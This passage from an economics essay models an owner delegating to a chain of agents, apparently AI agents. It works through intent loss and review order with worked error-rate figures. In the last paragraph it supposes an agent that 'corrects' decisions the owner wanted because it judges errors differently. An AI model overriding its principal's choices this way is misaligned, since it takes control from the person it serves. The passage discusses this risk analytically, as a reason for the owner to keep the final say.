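A conflict at the top wouldn't necessarily stop the firm from growing. Suppose the top agent carries out 80% of what the furniture maker wants, and each of the ten links below it preserves 99.9% of the top agent's intention. The agents at the bottom carry out 0.8 × 0.999^10, or 79%, of what she wants. Another ten links would reduce this only to 78%. In Williamson's model, a loss that occurs once, at the top, cuts revenue by the same fraction whatever the firm's size. The firm therefore keeps expanding as long as each new worker brings in more than it costs, even though the owner loses about a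 fifth of what she wants.

She could insist on making the final decisions. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Zhong that shows how this might make the decisions worse. In the model, each member of a chain can correct an error in a decision or introduce a new one. For simple yes-or-no decisions, the member with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last.

Suppose that 20% of the firm's draft decisions are wrong, and that the owner and her top agent review them in turn. The owner corrects 60% of the errors she sees and spoils 5% of the good decisions, a ratio of 12. The agent corrects 80% and spoils 10%, a ratio of 8. If the owner reviews last, 9.2% of the final decisions are wrong, compared with 11.2% if the agent does. If a better agent still corrects 80% but spoils only 4%, its ratio rises to 20, and the error rate is 7.5% with the owner last and 5.9% with the agent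 last.

The calculation assumes that the owner and the agent agree on what counts as an error. If they don't, the agent may "correct" decisions that the owner wanted, and letting it act last could leave her worse off even where the calculation shows a gain. She may therefore have reason to keep the final say even when her agent makes fewer mistakes.
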